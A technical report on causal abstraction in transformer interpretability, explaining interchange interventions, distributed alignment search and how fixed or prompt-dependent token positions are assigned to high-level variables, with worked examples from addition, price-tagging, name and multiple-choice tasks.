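# Token positions in causal abstraction: fixed and input-dependent locations for high-level variables in transformers

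## Causal models, transformers and the map between them

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a simple algorithm describes what a neural network computes. A researcher writes the algorithm as a few variables and rules, states where each variable is located in the network, and then alters the network there to see whether its output changes as the algorithm predicts. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal parts. Much of the work concerns language models built as transformers. In a transformer, a variable's location includes a token, which is one of the words, word pieces, numbers or punctuation marks into which the model divides its input. Choosing the token is easy when every prompt has the same shape but much harder when prompts differ in length or wording, and choosing the wrong token can invalidate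 the test.

### The grid of activations

A transformer keeps one vector for each token of the prompt, and each layer updates all of these vectors. The vector for a token, followed through the layers, is the **residual stream**. The name comes from the way the update works: a layer adds its result to the vector it received and does not overwrite it. If h(ℓ, t) stands for the vector after layer ℓ at token position t, then

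h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. It updates the vector at position t by adding a weighted sum of transformed vectors from other positions, and the model recomputes these weights for every prompt.

These vectors form a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. It treats a two-digit number as a single token, so the prompt "17+25=" has four tokens: "17", "+", "25" and "=". (The counts here leave out the start marker that many models put in front.) The grid for this prompt has 4 columns and 32 rows, or 128 vectors.

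Language models that generate text also use a causal attention mask. In training, such a model learns to predict each token from the vector at the position before it. If that vector had access to the next token, the model could copy the answer and would learn nothing. The mask therefore gives weight zero to every position after t when the model computes attention at t. After the first layer, h(1, t) depends only on tokens 1 to t. The second layer builds h(2, t) out of first-layer vectors at positions 1 to t, which depend on nothing later either, and the same holds at every layer above. Information can move up a column or to the right, never to the left. In "17+25=" the vector at "17" is the same at every layer, whatever number follows the plus sign. (The word "causal" in the name of the mask refers to this ordering and has no connection with causal models.)

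### A causal model for addition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that determines the variable's value from the others. An intervention overrides one of these rules and holds the variable at a chosen value, while every other variable keeps following its own rule. A neural network also fits this definition, with each activation as a variable. From here on, however, **causal model** refers only to the small, readable, high-level algorithm that a researcher proposes as a description of the network.

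One example of a causal model is the one for adding two-digit numbers in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. It follows the method children learn at school, splitting each number into a tens digit and a ones digit. A variable called the carry is 1 if the two ones digits sum to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's text has "greater than 10", which would lose the carry in 5 + 5.) The last digit of the answer is the sum of the ones digits modulo 10, and the part before it is the carry plus the two tens digits.

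For 17 + 25, the ones digits give 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the last digit is 2. The front part is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the answer is 42.

A network can answer 42 without computing anything like a carry. It might have memorised the sum, or it might combine a rough estimate of the sum's size with a separate rule for the last digit. Correct answers alone don't show which method the network uses, because all these methods produce the same outputs. The carry is an intermediate step, so a test for it has to involve the network's internal states.

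### Sites and the alignment map

To test the claim, we must specify which part of the network corresponds to the carry. A **site** is where an intervention acts in the network, specified by a layer, a token position and a set of features of the vector there. A feature may be a single coordinate or a direction that mixes many coordinates. An **alignment map** assigns each variable of the causal model to one or more sites. In the benchmark's illustration of the addition task, the map assigns the carry to two features of the residual stream at the second number's token.

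In the formal theory, an alignment has two components. The first sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the causal model and one for everything left over. The second translates the activations in a variable's group into values of that variable, such as "carry = 1" or "carry = 0". Nobody has to write this translation by hand because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues explain in the journal version of the same paper, one can run the network and the causal model on the same input and pair the network's activations with the causal model's values. For example, the activations in the carry's group on "17+25=" count as carry 1 because the causal model has carry 1 on that input.

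This construction fails if two inputs produce identical activations at the site but the causal model assigns them different values. No translation then exists, so the causal model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment map. This condition is enough to answer some questions about token positions without any experiment.

### Interchange interventions

An **interchange intervention** uses two prompts, a **base prompt** and a **source prompt** (many papers call the source the counterfactual). The researcher runs the network on the source, records the activations at the site, and then runs the network on the base while holding the site at the recorded values. The researcher also runs the causal model on the base, with the variable set to the value it has on the source. If the site carries the variable, the two altered runs should produce the same output.

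Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with base "17+25=" and source "30+47=". The steps go as follows.

1. On the source, the ones digits sum to 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0. On the base the carry is 1.
2. In the causal model, set the carry to 0 and compute the base again. The front part becomes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The last digit stays at 2, because its rule uses the ones digits of the base directly and does not go through the carry. The causal model now outputs 32 instead of 42.
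3. Run the network on "30+47=" and record the two chosen features at the token "47".
4. Run the network on "17+25=", but at the token "25", in the same layer, replace those two features with the recorded ones. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Compare the outputs. If the network also produces 32, this pair of prompts supports the alignment map.

The pair is useful because 32 is not the right answer to either prompt. If the site had no effect, the network would still output 42, and if it held the whole answer to the source, the network would output 77. Only a change to the carry, with the rest of the base calculation left intact, should give 32. This example illustrates what success would look like, but in the benchmark's experiments the evidence for a carry variable was weak.

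One pair proves little, so researchers score many. **Interchange intervention accuracy** (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the causal model's. Let D be a set of pairs of a base prompt b and a source prompt s. Write N(b; S ← s) for the network's output on b when site S holds its value from s, and H(b; X ← s) for the causal model's output on b when variable X holds its value from s. Then

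IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1{ N(b; S ← s) = H(b; X ← s) }, summed over all pairs (b, s) in D

The term in braces is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they don't. Geiger and colleagues point out that if base and source are always the same prompt, the intervention changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Before scoring, Mueller and colleagues discard every example on which the network gets the base or the source wrong, so that its mistakes at addition don't count against the alignment map.

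The score depends heavily on how the pairs are chosen. With uniformly random ones digits, 45 of the 100 combinations produce a carry, so two random prompts agree on the carry about half the time. When they agree, the causal model predicts no change, so a site with no influence would score about 50%. To make the test harder, Mueller and colleagues choose half of their pairs at random and build the other half so that the output must change, such as base 17 + 75 with source 11 + 71. On that mixture, a site with no influence would score about 25%. But the causal model's prediction for this example pair, 82, is also the correct answer to the source, so a site that held the source's answer rather than the carry would pass.

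### Learning the features

Nothing guarantees that a network stores a variable in a tidy set of coordinates. **Distributed alignment search** (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, learns from base and source pairs the linear subspace of a vector that carries a variable. It rotates the vector into a new coordinate system, swaps some of the new coordinates for those of the source, and rotates back. With a single source the whole operation comes to

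new vector = base vector + P(source vector − base vector)

where P is the projection onto the learned subspace. Inside the subspace the new vector agrees with the source, and in every direction at right angles to it the vector keeps its base value. The rotation starts out random. Gradient descent then adjusts it so that the network's output after the intervention comes as close as possible to the output of the causal model after the matching intervention. The network and the causal model stay frozen throughout, and only the rotation changes.

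The DAS paper has a small example of why this matters. A network with two hidden units computes the logical AND of two inputs, and its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. The causal model has a variable that copies the first input, and the first test assumes that the first hidden unit carries this variable. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), copying the first input from the source should change the answer to true. Swapping in the first hidden unit from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and a negative number means false. Undoing the rotation before the swap gives 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, which means true. The hypothesis about the network was right, but the first test used the wrong coordinates, and Geiger, Wu and colleagues call its negative conclusion "spurious".

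### The token position is a choice of its own

DAS corrects a wrong choice of coordinates within a vector, but the researcher still has to choose the vector. In basic DAS, the researcher fixes the layer, the token position and the number of dimensions before training starts. One reason is that rotating the vectors of several tokens together takes much more computation. In their language experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older transformer whose vectors have 768 numbers. The rotation matrix for one such vector has about 590,000 entries. A matrix for 20 tokens together would have about 236 million, 400 times as many. They therefore examined only the token that BERT's final layer uses for classification.

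Suppose a network computes the carry at the second number's token, but a researcher looks for it at the first number's token. Under the causal mask, the vector at "17" is identical for "17+25=" and "17+22=", although the carry is 1 for the first prompt and 0 for the second. The same activation would have to map to two different values, so no translation exists, as described above. Choosing another layer or training DAS for longer cannot help, because the vector at "17" contains no information about the second number at any layer.

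The interventions would also go wrong in a recognisable way. Perhaps the most useful thing to copy from "30" into "17" is the ones digit. If that transfer worked perfectly, the network would compute 10 + 25 and output 35, but the causal model predicts 32. The intervention would remove the carry, as intended, but it would also change the last digit.

Whether a position works for an intervention also depends on the layer. The network computes its answer from the vector at the last token, here "=", so any information from "25" has to reach that position through attention. Once it has, changing the vector at "25" is too late, and after the final layer such a change cannot affect the answer. A low IIA alone therefore does not show whether the network lacks a carry or the researcher intervened at the wrong layer or position.

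If every prompt had the form "17+25=", one could try all four token positions and keep the best. But in the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues phrase the sums in several ways so that the results do not depend on one wording. The table counts each word, number and punctuation mark as one token, which real tokenizers do only approximately.

| Prompt | Position of the second number | Token at position 3 |
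|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 = | 3 | 25 |
| The sum of 17 and 25 is: | 6 | of |
| Q: What is 17 plus 25? A: | 7 | What |
| Q: How much is 17 plus 25? A: | 8 | How |
| Q: What is the result of 17 plus 25? A: | 10 | What |

A site at position 3 is correct for the first wording but cannot work for the others. In "The sum of 17 and 25 is:", position 3 comes before either number, so its vector is the same whatever the numbers are. When base and source both have this wording, the source vector minus the base vector is zero, so the DAS update leaves the base vector unchanged for every subspace and the network still answers 42. A true hypothesis about the carry would fail here only because the site is at index 3 and the number is at index 6.

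The token can also move for reasons other than rewording. Gemma-2, Google's open model, gives each digit its own token, so "7+25=" is one token shorter than "17+25=" and the second number starts one place earlier. Mueller and colleagues observe that in multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct answer's token shifts with the length of the question. In each task, the causal model stays the same across prompts and has a single variable for the carry or the answer. This leaves open what an alignment map should assign to that variable when the right token's index varies across prompts.

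## Assigning a variable to a fixed token position

The simplest way to deal with a moving token is to keep it from moving. If every prompt has the form "17+25=", the second number is always the third token, and the alignment map can send the carry to position 3 for the whole dataset. A map like this, whose token positions are the same index for every prompt, is a **fixed alignment**. It takes some preparation:

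1. Write a template, which is a sentence with a few slots in which every other word stays the same.
2. List the words that may fill each slot, run them through the model's tokenizer, and discard any that break into more than one token. Every prompt now has the same length, and every slot has a constant index.
3. Give each variable of the causal model an index, or a short list of candidates. Under a causal mask, the index cannot come before the last input on which the variable depends. In "17+25=" this leaves the carry two candidates, "25" at position 3 and "=" at position 4.
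4. Run interchange interventions at each candidate index in each layer. With 32 layers and two candidates, that makes 64 sites. A study that uses DAS trains it separately at each one.
5. Choose the best site, then score it on pairs of prompts that played no part in the choice.

The same index refers to the same slot in the base and the source, so there is no need to work out which tokens correspond.

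### Hand-picked positions in BERT

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, before DAS existed. They studied a version of BERT trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. All the sentences came from a template with slots for a quantifier, adjective and noun, then a negation, adverb and verb, then a second quantifier, adjective and noun.

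Several of these places may be empty, and "not every" and "does not" take two words each, so without padding the sentences would range from 5 to 12 words. Geiger and colleagues put a filler token in each unused place, so every sentence has 12 tokens. The object's adjective and noun are then always at positions 11 and 12 in the premise and at 24 and 25 in the hypothesis, not counting BERT's start marker.

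Geiger and colleagues' causal model compares two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, phrase by phrase and has 14 intermediate variables. One is the relation between the two object noun phrases. If the premise has "odd idea" and the hypothesis has "idea", for example, the first entails the second. The researchers considered testing every location in the network intractable, so they specified a set of positions for each variable by hand and reused it at every layer. For a variable about a single word, they used the word's two tokens, one in each sentence. For the noun-phrase relation, they used four tokens, the adjective and noun in both sentences. Every variable also included the marker tokens at the start of the input and after each sentence. They skipped the last layer, where only the start marker's vector affects the output. That left 14 × 11 = 154 experiments at an average of 1.15 hours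 each, or about 177 hours of computing.

For each site, they took 1,000 examples that BERT had classified correctly, tried all one million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every interchange worked in both directions. The match held only on subsets of the data. For the object noun phrases, the largest subset came from layer 4 at the premise's adjective. Testing only the noun in each phrase would have missed it.

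The same study trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a variable off a vector. The probes could read the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location, but the interventions succeeded at only a few. So an intervention on a variable can fail at a location where a probe can read it.

The choice of index also depends on BERT's attention. BERT has no causal mask, so its vector at the premise's adjective can include information from the later hypothesis. In a model with a causal mask, such as Llama, the vector at that position could not encode any relation to the hypothesis.

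### The price-tagging task in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a much larger model with 7 billion parameters and a causal mask. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. In the price-tagging task, the instruction gives a lower and an upper price, an amount follows, and the model must answer yes if the amount lies between the two prices and no otherwise. Every number lies between 0.00 and 9.99 and has two decimals, and LLaMA's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so every prompt has the same number of tokens.

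Wu and colleagues compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. They used Boundless DAS, an extension of DAS that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. The baseline is the score with a random rotation instead of the learned one.

| Causal model | Variable tested | Baseline IIA | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower price? | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
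| Left and right boundary | That check, and whether the amount is below the upper price | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Mid-point distance | The point halfway between the two prices | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of prices, as one interval | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

Alpaca answers 85% of the prompts correctly, so the two boundary models score about as high as one could expect. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the boundaries and that the other two causal models are inaccurate.

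This conclusion is better supported for the boundary checks than for the mid-point and the bracket, because of the positions searched. The search used Boundless DAS at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, in seven of the 32 layers, and at the token just before the amount as a control. This range suits the boundary checks, since no token before the amount can contain a comparison with it. But the mid-point and the bracket depend only on the two prices, which appear earlier, in the instruction. Alpaca could store a mid-point at the last digit of the upper price, which is outside the searched range, and attention could copy it from there to the tokens of the amount. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that the searched tokens don't carry a mid-point that can be swapped than that Alpaca never computes one.

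The scores for the boundary checks were also high at different positions in different layers. They were high around position 75 in layer 10, shortly after the amount, fell at positions 76 to 79, and were high again at the last token in later layers. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the model completing the checks near position 75 and later copying the results to the last token. If so, no single position is right for every layer, even though all the prompts have the same shape.

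### What happened when the prompt changed

In one test of whether the alignments held in new settings, Wu and colleagues trained the left-boundary alignment with prices fixed at 5.49 and 8.49, then evaluated it unchanged with prices of 2.51 and 5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the first pair and 0.95 on the second. This is good evidence that the subspace carries the outcome of a comparison and not particular prices. But every token stayed at its old index, so the test doesn't show whether the alignment holds when tokens move.

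In a second test, the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The best IIA for the two-boundary model was 0.83, compared with 0.86 originally. Scores across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.87 with the original scores, or 0.92 without the top three layers at the last token. The scores in those layers at that position apparently have more to do with the word the model is about to output than with the boundary checks.

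In the test that matters most for token positions, Wu and colleagues put irrelevant text in front of the prompt. They had GPT-4 write 20 short prefixes, such as "Beans in my boots?", and evaluated the existing two-boundary alignment on the longer prompts. The best IIA was again 0.83. They call this a 2% drop, although their table shows a fall from 0.86 to 0.83. The pattern of scores correlated at 0.99 with the original. They conclude that the causal structure is robust to irrelevant details and to position in the input.

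A prefix of six tokens moves the token at position 75 to position 81. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they adjusted the indices for this. If they had kept intervening at position 75, they would have hit the token that used to be at position 69, and the whole pattern of scores would have shifted six columns to the right. That would make a correlation of 0.99 unlikely, so they almost certainly moved the sites along with the text or counted them from the end. The alignment that survived the prefixes was therefore with "the token shortly after the amount" rather than with position 75 itself.

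These tests also guard against a risk of searching many positions and reporting the best. When Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA network with random weights, the alignments scored from 0% to 69%, depending on the token. Always guessing the most frequent label scores 66%. On the robustness tests, the random network's alignment fell to 0%.

### Counting from the start, from the end, or by role

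A position counted from the start of the prompt stays correct as long as the text before it keeps the same number of tokens, even if text is added after it.

A position counted from the end of the prompt depends only on the tokens after it. Three of the five wordings of the addition task in the previous section's table are questions that end with "25? A:". The second number is always fourth from the end in these questions, because the same three tokens follow it. But in "17+25=" it is second from the end, so no single index from the end covers every wording either.

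Every prompt has a final token, whatever its length, and researchers often use that position. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi et al., 2026) studies whether a model keeps using the pronoun that a text has given to a person, and evaluates all its DAS interventions at the final token. In each pair, the base prompt contains a sentence about somebody else and the source prompt does not, so their lengths differ, but both end where the model is about to choose a pronoun.

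The remaining option is to name the position by its **role**, meaning what the token does in the prompt, whatever its index. The best-known set of roles comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one of two names occurs twice. The correct completion is the name that occurs only once. The paper uses five roles, shown here for two sentences made up for illustration: "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" and "Yesterday Tom and Anna met at the station and Tom gave a map to".

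| Role | Meaning | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IO | The indirect object, which is the answer | Anna, position 2 | Anna, position 4 |
| S1 | First mention of the repeated name (the subject) | Tom, position 4 | Tom, position 2 |
| S1+1 | The token right after S1 | left, position 5 | and, position 3 |
| S2 | Second mention of the repeated name | Tom, position 9 | Tom, position 10 |
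| END | The last token | to, position 13 | to, position 14 |

Position 2 holds the answer in the first sentence and the wrong name in the second, so an interchange at index 2 would swap activations between tokens with different roles. Defining positions by role avoids this problem and let Wang and colleagues describe one circuit for several templates. In that circuit, information about the repeated name moves from S1 to S2, partly through S1+1, and then to END, where it makes the model less likely to predict that name. Other components copy the remaining name from IO to END.

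Within a single template, a token's role is only a label for its index. Across several templates, one also needs a way to find the token with that role in each prompt, so the alignment is no longer fixed.

### Keeping only prompts of equal length

Allowing only one-token fillers is a severe restriction, since many names and technical terms take several tokens. A looser rule, still in use, allows longer words but keeps a pair of prompts only if both have the same number of tokens.

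Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, investigated whether language models guess what a drug does from the form of its name. For example, a model may treat the invented "dimicillin" as an antibiotic because of its ending. To find where in the model this happens, they used activation patching, which copies a whole vector from one run into another without learning a subspace. Each drug came in four versions: the real name, an invented stem with the real affix, the real stem with an invented affix, and a fully invented name. They kept a set of four only if its names all had the same number of tokens, its full prompts did too, and the model clearly distinguished the real name from the fully invented one. They started with 653 drugs, and these conditions left 168 sets covering 56 affixes.

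Such a filter can change which cases a study covers. Tokenizers tend to split common words into fewer, longer pieces, so a well-known drug name may have fewer tokens than an invented one and be excluded. This could matter here because Mo and colleagues also found that one of their models, OLMo-3, relied less on affixes for names that were frequent in its training data, at least in multiple-choice questions. A sample with few familiar names would then make the reliance on affixes look more typical than it is. However, they found no significant correlation between that reliance and how the tokenizer splits a name, which makes a large distortion less likely.

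Garg and Beck (2026) used the filter in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models recover the right answer from damaged prompts. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, scrambled their letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deletion and insertion change the number of tokens, so in the pretrained models Garg and Beck patched only prompts with replaced or scrambled words, and dropped any of these whose token count had changed. Patching had the largest effect at the damaged tokens in early layers and at undamaged tokens, especially the last one, in later layers. The patching results for these models therefore don't cover deletion, one of the two kinds of damage that reduced accuracy most.

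Tokens can still be misaligned when two prompts have equal length. If one replacement word is a token shorter than the original and a later one is a token longer, the total stays the same but everything between them shifts by one position. Garg and Beck counted a position as damaged when its token differed between the two prompts, so they would have counted these shifted but intact words as damaged. Matching the token length of each slot, as Mo and colleagues did for the drug name, avoids this.

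Trinley and colleagues followed the stricter one-token rule and tested only "he", "she" and "they". They excluded the newer pronoun "xe", which tokenizers usually split, and acknowledged that they could not tell whether models handle such pronouns by the same mechanisms. Earlier behavioural work found that models do worst on "xe".

Each of these rules removes pairs from the set on which a study computes IIA. The remaining prompts follow the template, have fillers with the required number of tokens, and often include only those that the model answers correctly. If a study reports an IIA of 0.9 on these prompts, it needs a further test to show that the result extends to paraphrases, longer names or added context. Wu and colleagues ran such a test with their prefixes.

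### The last token of a name

When a name can have several tokens, the researcher has to decide which of them the variable belongs to. Researchers usually choose the last, with good reason, because the causal mask prevents the vectors at earlier tokens from depending on later ones. If a tokenizer splits "ampicillin" into "amp", "ic" and "illin", only the last of the three vectors can depend on the entire name.

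Measurements by Mo and colleagues support this practice. In Meditron3, a medical language model, they copied the vector of one token at a time from a prompt with the real affix into the prompt with the fully invented name, and measured how much the probability of the matching drug definition rose. The largest rise in any layer was 0.004 at the first token of the name, 0.023 at the middle tokens, 0.086 at the second-to-last and 0.176 at the last. They therefore applied DAS at the name's last token in OLMo-3. Intervening on a single learned direction there changed the model's top answer to the source prompt's answer in 45% of cases at best, in layers 7 to 10. The effect collapsed after layer 17.

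Drug names are a favourable case for the last token, since their informative part is often the ending. Even so, the second-to-last token had about half as much effect as the last. The same measurement would be useful for names whose informative part comes first.

The last token of a phrase is not always the best position. In BERT, which has no causal mask, the best position for the object noun phrases was the adjective, not the final noun. In Alpaca, the boundary checks scored higher just after the amount than at any of its digits. The role S1+1 exists because GPT-2 small moves information about a name onto the following token. Some researchers therefore learn the position from data instead of assuming the last token.

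The causal mask favours the last token of a name as the location for a variable, but it can also rule that token out. One of Trinley and colleagues' causal models has a variable that binds an occupation to its pronoun. Their prompts begin with sentences like "The technician thought that they had been having a bad day." Because "technician" comes before "they", its vector contains no information about the pronoun at any layer. The bound pair can only be represented at "they" or later, for instance where the text mentions the technician again.

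## Letting the position depend on the prompt

A role such as "the second number" means the same thing in every wording of a sum, but an intervention needs a token index. A **location function**, written L_X, takes a prompt and returns the token position or positions for the variable X. For the carry in the addition task, the rule could be "the last token of the second number", which returns 3 for "17 + 25 =" and 7 for "Q: What is 17 plus 25? A:". An alignment map that gets its positions from a location function is a **dynamic alignment**.

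### Reading at one index and writing at another

The researcher evaluates the location function on both prompts in each pair. The output for the source s is the **read position**, the token that supplies the value. The output for the base b is the **write position**, the token that receives it. An interchange intervention in layer ℓ then works as follows.

1. Run the network on s and record the vector h_s(ℓ, L_X(s)).
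2. Run the network on b up to layer ℓ, and change the vector at position L_X(b) to h_b(ℓ, L_X(b)) + P(h_s(ℓ, L_X(s)) − h_b(ℓ, L_X(b))), where P is the projection onto the learned subspace, as in DAS.
3. Let the remaining layers run and compare the output with the causal model's.

With source "30 + 47 =" and base "Q: What is 17 plus 25? A:", the intervention copies the carry's representation from position 3 in the source to position 7 in the base. The causal model stays the same because its variables have no token positions, so it still predicts 32.

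The projection P has no index either. DAS trains one rotation on all the pairs, wherever their read and write positions fall, so a dynamic alignment includes the claim that the network encodes the variable the same way at position 3 as at position 7.

An alignment is fixed when L_X is constant. The simplest non-constant rule is "the last token", which returns the length of the prompt. A study that intervenes on the last token of prompts of different lengths therefore uses a dynamic alignment.

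### A multiple-choice question

Mueller and colleagues built one of their tasks from questions about the color of an object. Their sample question is "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with the choices "A. gray", "B. black", "C. white" and "D. brown". The prompt starts with "Question:" and ends with "Answer:", and the model should reply D.

If we simplify a real tokenizer's output by counting each word, letter and punctuation mark as one token and ignoring line breaks, "Question:" takes positions 1 and 2, and the question takes 3 to 13. Each choice takes three tokens, so the letters A, B, C and D are at positions 14, 17, 20 and 23. "Answer:" takes 26 and 27.

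Lengthening the question to "A box in the kitchen is brown. What color is the box in the kitchen?" adds six tokens, so every letter moves six positions to the right. The correct letter, D, is now at position 29, and position 23 holds B, the letter of a wrong choice.

The third row of the table keeps the short question but makes the box black.

| Prompt | Letter of the fourth choice | Letter of the correct choice | Last token |
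|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, brown box | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Long question, brown box | 29 | 29 | 33 |
| Short question, black box | 23 | 17 | 27 |

Mueller and colleagues use multiple-choice questions to argue that alignments "will not be static, even in the simplest cases". They therefore let researchers submit an alignment that selects the vector separately for each prompt, such as the vector at the correct answer's token.

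The stated reason is that questions differ in length. In this small dataset, length alone would not require a location function that depends on the words, because the fourth choice's letter is always fifth from the end. But counting can't find the correct letter in all three prompts. The first and third have the same length and arrangement, yet the correct letter is at different positions. In the benchmark's other multiple-choice task, which uses grade-school science questions, the choices can also differ in length, and when they do, counting from the end doesn't find the fourth letter either.

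### Rules based on the layout and rules based on the answer

A layout-based rule can locate the letter of the fourth choice using only which tokens belong to which part of the prompt. Locating the letter of the correct choice requires an answer-based rule, which uses some or all of the solution to the task. Changing a fact in the prompt without changing the number of tokens shows the difference between the two kinds of rule. When "brown" becomes "black", the fourth choice's letter stays at position 23, but the correct choice's letter moves to position 17.

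Layout-based rules don't require a template. The benchmark includes the RAVEL task, which covers the country, continent and language of cities with prompts like "Paris is on the continent of". Mueller and colleagues test the last token of the city's name, among other positions. Half of their source prompts are random Wikipedia sentences that contain a city, so the name can appear anywhere. Applying the rule means searching the text for the name, with a convention for sentences that mention the city twice. It doesn't require knowing that Paris is in Europe, which is the information the experiment is meant to find in the vector.

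Finding the position of the correct choice's letter requires knowing the answer. In the color task, the answer is in the prompt, and a short program could look it up. For science questions, a researcher needs the answer key. An answer-based alignment therefore can't be applied to questions whose answers are unknown, while a layout-based one works on any prompt that has the right parts.

Some rules that seem to depend on the answer have an equivalent that depends only on the prompt's layout. In sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", Wang and colleagues label the name that appears once IO, and the first and second mentions of the repeated name S1 and S2. Locating IO and S1 requires finding which of the first two names is repeated, which solves the task. S2 is always the third name in these sentences, so a rule can locate it by counting names instead of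 comparing them.

The causal mask shows how much an answer-based rule contributes in multiple-choice questions. In the short question about the black box, the letter B is at position 17 and the word "black" is at position 19. The vector at B cannot depend on later words, so it contains no information about the color in choice B. Exchanging "black" and "white" between choices B and C therefore leaves the vector at position 17 unchanged at every layer, although the correct letter becomes C.

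A fixed alignment at position 17 therefore fails, just as a fixed alignment for the carry fails at the first number. The answer-based rule avoids this by selecting the letter C at position 20. The vector there can carry the letter's identity and its place in the list, but the location function supplies the information that this letter is correct, so such rules may inflate the results. The last token doesn't have this problem, because its vector can depend on the whole prompt.

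### Does a moving position fit the theory?

The formal alignment in *Causal Abstraction* sorts the network's variables into separate groups, called cells, that are the same for every prompt. The vector h(ℓ, 23) is therefore either always in X's cell or never in it. A dynamic alignment would put it inside for the short question about the brown box and outside for the long one, so taken literally it is not an alignment. It also cannot literally support constructive abstraction, which is the relation a causal model must have to the network under a formal alignment.

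If X's cell contained all the positions of layer ℓ, every interchange would replace the entire layer with the source's, because the definition covers only interventions that set a whole cell. The later layers would then receive nothing from the base, and the network would answer the source question.

Another option is to group the prompts by L_X and test a fixed alignment within each group. This works for layout-based rules, though it excludes pairs from different groups. It fails when L_X is the position of the correct choice's letter. Every short question with that letter at position 23 has the fourth choice as its answer, so a variable for the answer's place in the list would have the same value in base and source, and no interchange within the group could change it.

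The following reconciliation is original to this report and builds on Geiger and colleagues' definitions. It keeps the cells fixed and changes the description of the network instead.

1. Add blank tokens after each prompt until all prompts have the same length. Under a causal mask, the blanks cannot affect the vectors before them, and the output still comes from the last real token.
2. Choose a standard slot, say slot 1. For a prompt x, let σ_x be the permutation that swaps positions 1 and L_X(x) and leaves the others alone. Define new variables g(ℓ, j) = h(ℓ, σ_x(j)). Slot 1 then holds h(ℓ, L_X(x)), whatever the prompt.
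3. Keep the tokens x alongside the rearranged vectors. The full recoding is τ(x, h) = (x, g).
4. Assign X to slot 1, or to a subspace of the vector there.

The recoding swaps positions 1 and 23 in the short question about the brown box, and positions 1 and 29 in the long one. Both swaps move the vector at the letter D to position 1, and X's cell is the same for both prompts.

The same paper contains a precedent for the blanks. Geiger and colleagues describe bubble sort, a simple sorting algorithm, as a causal model with infinitely many variables. For a short list, the variables beyond its end take a blank value, so one model covers lists of every length.

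The recoding is invertible because it keeps the tokens. We can't tell from the rearranged vectors alone whether the one in slot 1 came from position 23 or 29, but we can use the tokens to recompute L_X(x) and undo the swap.

The paper calls a recoding a bijective translation if it maps complete settings of the old variables one-to-one onto complete settings of the new ones. The recoding τ does this because it only reorders vectors for any given prompt, and the definition allows the reordering to depend on the prompt. For the interventions that DAS uses, Geiger and colleagues also require the translation to leave the input variables unchanged and the intervention to target other variables. Both conditions hold here, and they keep the swap stable because an intervention on slot 1 doesn't change the tokens, which determine the swap. A location function that depended on activations, such as "the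 token that receives the most attention", could pick a different position after the intervention, and the inverse swap might then move the value to the wrong place.

So for a given base prompt b, the construction matches the dynamic interchange intervention. We run the network on b, rearrange the vectors, put the source's slot-1 value into slot 1, and undo the rearrangement. This takes the value from position L_X(s) in the source and puts it at position L_X(b) in the base.

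### Where the recoding fails

Difficulties start when the prompt changes after the translation. In this theory a network has default input values, and giving it a prompt is itself an intervention that overrides them. The rules of the translated network come from the formula

F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*)))

which undoes the translation, applies the network's own rules F, and translates the result. But F also resets the tokens to their defaults, so the final translation uses the default prompt's swap.

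Suppose the default is the short question about the brown box. The rule for slot 1 then always fetches the vector at position 23. If we give the translated network the long question, slot 1 receives the vector at B, although the correct letter is D at position 29. This error cannot occur with an ordinary rotation, because the rotation is the same for every prompt.

In the original network, the same problem shows up when the order of interventions changes the result. Setting the prompt to the long question and then intervening on slot 1 puts the value at position 29, whereas building the intervention on the default prompt and then changing the prompt puts it at position 23. This violates Geiger and colleagues' condition that interventions on different variables give the same result in either order.

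Their more general kind of intervention, the interventional, offers a way out. Instead of holding a variable at a constant, an interventional takes the network's existing rules and returns new ones, and the new rules may depend on the old. For a value v, define J_v by giving every position t in layer ℓ this rule:

- if t = L_X(current tokens), take the value v;
- otherwise, follow the old rule.

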